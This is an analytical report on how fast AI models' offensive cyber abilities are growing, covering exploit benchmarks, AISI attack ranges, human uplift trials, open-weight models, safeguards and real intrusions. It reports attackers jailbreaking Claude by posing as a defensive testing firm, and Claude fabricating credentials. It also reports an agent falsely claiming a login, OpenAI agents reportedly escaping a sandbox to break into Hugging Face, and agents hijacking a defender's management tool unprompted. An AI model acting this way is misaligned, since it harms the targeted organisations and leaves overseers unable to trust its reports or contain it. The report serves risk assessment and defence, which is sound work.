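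AgentFlow, a study of much larger systems, found that the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of command-line tasks, depending on its scaffold. Those tasks were not specifically about hacking, but AgentFlow also used an automatically improved scaffold and an open-weight model to search a production browser for flaws. The search found ten zero-days, including two critical sandbox escapes, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. Finding serious flaws therefore does not always require a frontier model. The search used 192 specialised processors for a week, which is beyond the means of a hobbyist but not of a well-funded group.

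They also complain that tests overstate harm. They made 225 attempts to get harmful answers out of Claude Sonnet 4, on subjects such as explosives and phishing. An AI judge scored 40% as successful, but a person who read those answers found nothing an attacker could act on. For GPT-4o, the AI judge's figure was 61% and the person's was 46%. Only one person read the answers, but GPT-4o also did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 under automated grading with a looser standard that gave credit for partial compliance.

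This criticism applies less to ExploitBench or ExploitGym, where an exploit has to run code or retrieve a secret and a refusal scores nothing. These tests can exaggerate the danger in other ways, because they give the model a flaw to exploit, often switch defences off, and leave out the work of reaching a victim unnoticed.

The objection applies much less to comparisons in which only the model changes. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) ran several of Anthropic's models in the same scaffold, with safeguards off. N-days are flaws whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere, and comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals roughly where the flaw was. The models received 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and 21 for the Windows kernel without its source code. The table shows how many flaws each model turned into a crash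 and then into a working exploit.

| Target and model | Crash | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 |
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 |
| Windows, Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Windows, Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 |

The two models were fairly close in their ability to trigger flaws, but one was much better at exploiting them. The scaffold can't explain that gap, though a better one might have narrowed it. Anthropic was testing its own products, and the Firefox runs used only the JavaScript engine, not the full browser. Still, the pattern matches the ExploitBench results, where every model could trigger the flaws but almost none could take control.

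The ability to find flaws seems to have spread to many models before the ability to build exploits did. In April, Carlini and colleagues were already advising defenders to use publicly available models, which they said could find many hundreds of flaws in software nobody had yet searched this way. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reports that an outside firm, Xint Code, ran a language model on the Linux kernel for "about an hour" and ended up with a flaw and a stable root exploit for many versions of Linux.

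Stronger models have also made exploits quick and fairly cheap to develop. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model use. Its first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and Mozilla had published the fix for that flaw 18 days before the repaired browser reached users. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one. Ratings based on how hard a flaw would be for a human expert to exploit may no longer be a safe guide to which repairs can wait.

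OpenAI's Linux work shows that it can be hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the model when other things may have changed too. According to ENTER.CO's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits in July for about $514,000. The October run produced nearly six times as many for a little over twice the money. The newer model probably accounts for much of the increase, but OpenAI also had three months to improve the scaffold.

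## Carrying an attack through a whole network

A working exploit gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. To reach a company's research files, she usually has to move from there through a network she has never seen.

Suppose an attacker starts on a receptionist's computer. A scan shows her 300 other machines, most of them useless. In a shared folder she finds a script containing a password. The password fails on the first five servers she tries and works on the sixth. That server holds a second password, for an account that can open the research files, but only from one workstation, whose address she saw in the scan three hours earlier. This attack takes patience, some judgement about when to give up on a dead end, and a good memory, but it doesn't require a new exploit.

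Long attacks are difficult for a model because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When scan results and failed commands fill that space, the scaffold has to summarise or drop older material, which may include a password the model still needs. Feedback is also less reliable than in exploit development, where a tool can check each attempt. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes an agent that tried default passwords on a server, received the HTTP status code for success and reported that it had logged in, although the server had sent it back to the login page.

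### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out whole attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

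With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. A real improvement is more likely because Cooling Tower was solved for the first time. If the model did improve, its name doesn't fully identify what AISI tested, because its developer may keep training it after the first results come out.

Both ranges were easier than a real company's network in some important ways. They were small, nobody was defending them, and AISI gave the models a foothold inside. They also contained weaknesses for the models to find, so a model that finished had shown that it could discover and follow a route that somebody had made possible. The test was still demanding, since every earlier model had stopped partway through The Last Ones.

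### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

Zero Energy, the test range described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The fictional company keeps its Windows accounts in three separate groups, for corporate staff, network management and research, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation,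 internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines.

AISI did not plant a route to the target. The NCSC's review found no complete route, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this from another site's summary.

Each model started on a Linux machine connected to the network, with no login for the company's Windows systems. It was told only to recover the password hash of the research group's main administrator account, with no other guidance. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and Windows will often accept it in place of the password.

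| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Based on the median figures, both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

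These results are much less likely to be luck than the earlier ones. A model with a true success rate of 75% would solve all 12 runs only about 3% of the time. The models also designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and Windows internals. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where carefully following known techniques may have been enough.

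### How much the setup helped

AISI's most awkward caveat is that the range's router mistakenly let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. AISI acknowledged that the models had started from "assumed compromise", though still without any passwords. Zero Energy therefore provides good evidence of what Astra can do once it has a connection inside such a network, but little evidence of whether it can get in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test both starting positions separately.

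The network was also missing some defences. Its protective software could respond automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for alerts or removing intruders. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets from the rest of a computer. The models were hunting for a login secret, so its absence may have helped them, but AISI's runs can't show how much. The systems also lacked updates issued from September onwards, so they were more than two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

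OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off too, so the results show what the models can do, which may be more than a criminal could get from the versions OpenAI sells. The goal was also narrow, since a real intruder might still have had to find the valuable files and copy them out without being noticed.

The small size of the network could have made the test easier or harder. It had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on, and little irrelevant material to sort through. But it also had no staff to trick and no forgotten old systems, both common ways into real companies. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look up techniques or download tools as an attacker would.

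AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model might have improved them. Zero Energy is evidence of what the models can do on their own. AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, so the results are only indirect evidence of that.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, he said the results were not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

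Those statements are compatible because many companies are less secure than Zero Energy. Haigh's estimate depends partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, which outsiders can't check. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and expected open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. According to Diario TI, he also said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. The fastest run took just over five hours, so a company that reads its alerts the next morning might be too late.

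### How fast the length of tasks has grown

AISI doesn't have enough ranges to measure a trend, so it uses a larger set of shorter tasks. These are self-contained and test particular skills, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

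A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may be much faster or slower than the expert.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At that faster rate, the time horizon grows about 5.9-fold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

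Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used a similar method and tested ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had time horizons of about three hours. The three-hour figure can't be compared directly with AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, partly because the models are newer and partly because Lyptus required success only 50% of the time.

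All of these estimates depend on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the data of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. The evidence that the horizon has recently doubled at least about twice a year is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

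The results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write, and a model that can use more of them can try more things. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. Lyptus used 2 million for its three-hour estimate. On AISI's ranges, models could use up to 100 million, and AISI found that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

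GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's limit of 2.5 million for short tasks. At the price of that run, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, and an attacker with a valuable target would be unlikely to stop at that amount. AISI also found that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so a fixed low limit probably understates both what the best models can do and how fast they have improved.

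If AISI removed the limit, success rates would be too high for it to calculate a horizon. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time with the limit, and the sixth every time after AISI lifted it.

Despite its perfect score on those long tasks, Mythos Preview failed 11 of 20 runs of The Last Ones across its two versions. This is partly because the range is long, taking an expert about 20 hours, but the models could also use up to 40 times as many tokens on it. Carrying out a long attack from start to finish seems to be harder than using the separate skills it requires.

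### When somebody is defending

Neither time horizons nor AISI's ranges include an active defender. Irregular tested one relevant skill, evading detection, when it assessed GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. On single tasks that simulated network attacks, Astra succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. At least on these short tests, Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, even though it solved Zero Energy every time and Sol never did.

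*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on two cyber ranges, one modelled on a company and one on a military organisation. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, told to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one specialised in security. The defender had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings before the attacker arrived. It then watched for alerts, and it blocked addresses and locked accounts. Each of the 20 experiments lasted about six hours.

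The attackers won all ten experiments on the company network and none of the ten on the military one, regardless of which model defended. In eight of the ten company experiments, they took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for inspecting and managing every machine, and used it to send their own commands. Their instructions had not suggested this.

It is hard to tell how much the defenders contributed on the military network. In earlier work that Balassone and colleagues cite, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military range, compared with 4 hours for a company one, so an attacker with less than six hours might have failed even without a defender. They argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans. The defender may have closed those routes, but confirming this would require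 an undefended run of the same length.

The earlier work did include undefended runs, and compared with those, AI defenders reduced attackers' success rates by between 0% and 55%. Both results come from a small number of simulated networks. The lead researchers' company, Alias Robotics, makes the agents and the specialised defender model.

### A live university network

Lin and colleagues ran their comparison on the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities, starting with an ordinary student account. The researchers built one of the scaffolds, ARTEMIS, for long attacks. It keeps a task list and notes, summarises its progress between sessions, and starts extra agents to follow up several leads at once.

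Participants earned points for each flaw based on how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit. The table compares the best professional with four of the AI entries.

| Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
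| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The cheaper version, at $18 an hour, beat only half of the professionals.

The scaffold can make a large difference in a long attack. GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high with the ARTEMIS scaffold as with CyAgent. On Cybench's short capture-the-flag challenges, the two combinations had performed almost equally, at 48.6% and 45.9%. A test of short tasks can therefore miss most of what a good scaffold adds.

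ARTEMIS was weaker than the best professionals at using one flaw to go further, the part of an attack that matters most for taking over a network. It tended to report a flaw and move on. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a web-based remote console, but ARTEMIS reported only minor faults in the console and missed the serious one. ARTEMIS did better on another server, whose encryption was so old that modern browsers would not connect to it. The professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line and exploited the server.

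When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising a promising lead than carrying out the attack. The models were from 2025, so some of these weaknesses have probably shrunk since.

The study measured flaws found in ten hours, not control of the whole network, and had too few participants for firm statistical conclusions. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which had made no such allowances. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

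## Who gets the capability, and what it adds for them

Most results so far come from models working alone or set up by experts. They show what a model can do, but how much it helps also depends on the person using it. An expert who can already break into a network may only save time. A beginner may be able to do something she couldn't before, or she may gain nothing because she doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell when the model is wrong.

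### How a trial measures uplift

The direct way to measure uplift is to recruit people of similar skill, give a random half of them a model, and set everyone the same tasks. The split should be random because people who already use AI may be more skilled or more motivated hackers. The group without the model should still have search engines and ordinary hacking tools, as an attacker would. Researchers can then measure uplift separately for novices and more skilled people.

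Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition, in which the model does the tasks alone. If people using the model do no better than the model by itself, they may just be passing on its answers, and their own skill matters little. To express the uplift, they propose a ratio:

*U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it*

A U of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio can mislead when few people succeed unaided. Raising the success rate from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5, while raising it from 40% to 80% gives a U of only 2, although the second adds ten times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without the model and anyone succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. This is reasonable, but a single participant who succeeds by luck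 could make U infinite.

Few trials of this kind have covered cybersecurity. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons. The ninth is a hacking exercise at Meta, in which 62 internal volunteers worked both with and without the model. Meta found no significant difference between the two and released no data. Because the same volunteers did both, practice may have affected the result.

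### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges included three complete attack chains. Half the participants could use AI models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

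Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most chain-completion results. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

The trial was too small to settle whether novices gain more. If the participants had been split evenly into two skill levels, each comparison would have involved about 39 people with AI and 39 without. The margin of error on a difference between groups of that size is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so an 18-point gain could be luck, but the true gain could also be 30 points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety researchers design trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry them, since missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false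 alarm.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: the model gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. This kind of uplift might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than the number who succeed.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower novices finish, their times would make its effect on speed look smaller than it was.

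### From chatbots to agents

The trial's models were out of date by the time RAND published it in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model use. Human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

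Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do things that non-experts could not do in 2025. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it on novices. They added what Vaccaro and colleagues would call a model-alone condition and did not repeat the human trial. A novice with an agent would still have to choose a victim, reach its systems and avoid being caught. The challenges required none of these steps, and the target systems were vulnerable and undefended.

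The follow-up shows how quickly a trial's results can become misleading. The 2025 results suggested that novices gain little from chatbots that explain what to do, but an agent does most of the task for them.

Another comparison suggests that experts gain more. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the results of a three-day Hack The Box competition with 36 challenges, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Across all levels, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as those without. Among elite teams the figure was up to 4.1 times, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in other ways.

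The two patterns could both be right. On an easy task, experts have little room to improve, so novices gain more. On a hard task, an expert may be able to correct an agent that has gone wrong, while a novice just follows it. As agents need less correction, the expert's advantage should shrink. But these studies are too few and too different to establish this explanation, or to show whether AI helps novices or experts more overall.

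"Novice" is also a vague description of an attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A fraud gang with no hackers but plenty of money and months to spare is a novice only in technical sophistication and knowledge of the field. It might get much more from an agent than a volunteer with eight hours would.

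### Predicting uplift from test scores

New models arrive faster than researchers can run human trials. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating uplift from scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers already run:

*U ≈ β₁ × score on test 1 + β₂ × score on test 2 + …*

Each β is a weight showing how much a higher score on that test tends to raise uplift. Researchers would calculate the weights from earlier models tested in both benchmarks and human trials. They could then use the formula to predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and run another human trial if the prediction passed a preset limit or as an occasional check. For cybersecurity, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining tests of general coding with tests of writing exploits and breaking into systems.

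There isn't enough data yet to fit a formula that predicts uplift from test scores. Estimating even two or three weights would take many trials of different models, and the Meta and RAND trials found almost no significant uplift to learn from. A formula fitted to 2025 chatbots would probably also fail for agents, since people may get far more from the same model when it can run commands itself. Once models reach 100% on a test, as GPT-6 Astra has on ExploitBench, the score can't rise even if uplift does.

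The trials are a substitute for crime, because researchers can't ask volunteers to rob a company. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a more dangerous one. They suggest that results on the safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. But in their appendix they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6% of the variation, so a safe task could meet that minimum and still be a poor predictor of uplift on the dangerous one.

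Murray and colleagues had no trial data, so they had to ask experts to convert benchmark scores into risk. Their human and simulated estimates differed widely, which shows how much guesswork the conversion involves.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers can benefit only from models they can access. The companies that own the strongest models decide who may use them, while open-weight models are available to everyone. How quickly a new ability spreads therefore depends partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

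AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. AISI used two methods to find the closed model that each open one matched, then counted the months between their release dates.

The first method used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, was five months behind. The second method used whole simulated attacks, including The Last Ones. On these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new.

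In 2025 AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. It is less confident in the estimate from the simulated attacks because it has few of them, but a larger gap there is plausible because long attacks require more than the separate skills involved.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put GLM-5.2's overall level close to that of GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. That assessment covers much more than hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but neither government body's results support a gap that small.

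A stronger open model followed a month later. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two agencies tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models.

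Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits. On ExploitBench, it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models averaged 20. A lag like this can't be measured in months until the slower model catches up. AISI's figure of four to seven months is how long open models took to match what closed models could do by February. AISI warns that it doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April.

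### The Vals test and the price of an attack

By November the gap between restricted and open-weight models looked small on at least some network attacks. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested several on two simulated corporate networks, according to a Wired report relayed by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. In one test the model had to get in through a company's public website, and in the other it had to break into one company to reach another. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol restricted to approved customers achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%.

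Those figures are averages over the two scenarios, according to the-geek.ru's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. In the harder, two-company scenario, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If the overall figures are simple averages, DeepSeek was slightly ahead in the easier scenario, by about 78% to 75%. So the overall difference is small, but the difference was probably larger on the attack that needed more steps.

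Two scenarios are too few to show that open models have caught up in general. GPT-6 Sol is also a different model from the more specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Still, DeepSeek's result suggests that restricting access to GPT-6 Sol kept only a modest part of its network-attack ability from the public.

The price difference was much larger. The table sets the cost of model use in the Vals test beside AISI's figures from July.

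| What the cost covers | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Vals, one run | GPT-6 Sol: $17–46 | DeepSeek: $2–3 |
| AISI, one long run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| AISI, the same | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| AISI, one short task both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| AISI, the same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

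AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's costs could differ. Cheaper runs can also achieve less. DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19, made less progress through The Last Ones than the more expensive models did.

The saving hardly matters for an attack on one valuable target, because even $46 is trivial next to a ransom of $100,000. It matters more to someone attacking many targets at once. One run against each of 10,000 companies would cost between $170,000 and $460,000 with GPT-6 Sol, but only $20,000 to $30,000 with DeepSeek. A much smaller gang might be able to afford such a campaign at the lower price, provided that it could also deal with the victims. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, points out that low prices also help companies test their own defences.

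Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a personal computer has. An attacker without suitable servers would have to rent them or pay a company that runs the model. That company could watch for abuse and close accounts, but the attacker could choose among several such companies.

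### What safeguards can hold back

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use several layers of protection against misuse. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs separate filters over what users ask, and looks for misuse afterwards. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. If someone finds a gap in these protections, the company can fix it for every user at once.

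OpenAI tested its models against cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do something its safeguards forbid. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore failed to refuse 41% of the requests, nearly five times Astra's 8.5%.

OpenAI measured this itself, on requests that it chose. The share of criminals stopped in practice could differ from 91.5%, because they may use methods that the tests don't cover or get caught by the other layers. The figure also doesn't measure how often Astra turns away legitimate users, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

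In the RAND trial, refusals mostly slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups. Later safeguards are probably stricter, so this is weak evidence about Astra.

Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face analysed the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial US models refused to process the attack data, so its investigators used GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to ChinaTechNews's *OpenAI GPT 6 Escaped Sandbox to Hack HuggingFace* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders had faced high refusal rates.

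Vetted access is meant to give defenders more capability without giving it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of approved access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, has them attest to how they will use the models, and monitors what they do. Since September it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

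OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as combining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95% of them. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2% with Blue access. Since removing the filters for Blue users made so little difference, the model's own training must have been blocking nearly all of these requests. These are again the company's own figures, but they show how much depends on vetting people for Red, since anyone who got access dishonestly would face few refusals.

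Governments can restrict access too, though not always precisely. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, including for defensive uses.

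None of these measures lets a developer control a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's machine. The developer can't see how that person uses the model, close their account or withdraw the model, and filters work only if the person runs them. Training the model to refuse still has some effect, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. In the joint test, which took place before Kimi K3's weights were public, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

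A developer can at least delay releasing a model's weights. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave the company time for more tests, but two weeks is very little time for everyone else to repair vulnerable software.

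Safeguards on a closed model can therefore deny attackers only the capabilities that the best open model lacks. In mid-2026 those still included most of the ability to build difficult exploits, but a shrinking part of the ability to get through a poorly defended network. If open models stay four to seven months behind, restrictions on a new closed model mainly give defenders that much time before attackers can use an equally capable open one.

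## What attackers have done with models

Since November 2025, AI developers, security companies and police have described real intrusions in which models did much of the technical work. Some of these accounts are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded at only a few.

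*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes how the attackers divided the work with Claude. They chose the targets, such as major technology companies and financial institutions, and got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then gathered information about the targets on its own. Anthropic estimated that people did at most 20 minutes of work in key phases, while Claude worked for several hours.

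Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. This figure measures labour, not how many of the intrusions would have failed without Claude. Claude also fabricated some results, including credentials that did not work, so people had to check its output. Anthropic could read the sessions on its own servers, which gave it better evidence of what the model did than most investigators have. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account for both the percentage and the attribution.

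### A ransomware attack in ten hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a 2026 ransomware case that the team investigated for the victim. The attacker got in through an interface that the victim had exposed to the internet for other programs to use. AI agents then mapped the internal network and searched the victim's source code for passwords that programmers had left there. Those passwords opened the system that stored administrators' credentials, and the attacker went on to steal keys to the victim's cloud services. An attempt to plant backdoors in the victim's cloud configuration failed because the victim's rules for changing protected files blocked it.

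The attack took less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. Two weeks is about 80 working hours, or 336 hours in total, so the attack was between 8 and 34 times as fast, if the estimate is right. The attacker used no new zero-day. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions. That person also had an agent write the victim an 80-page audit of its weaknesses.

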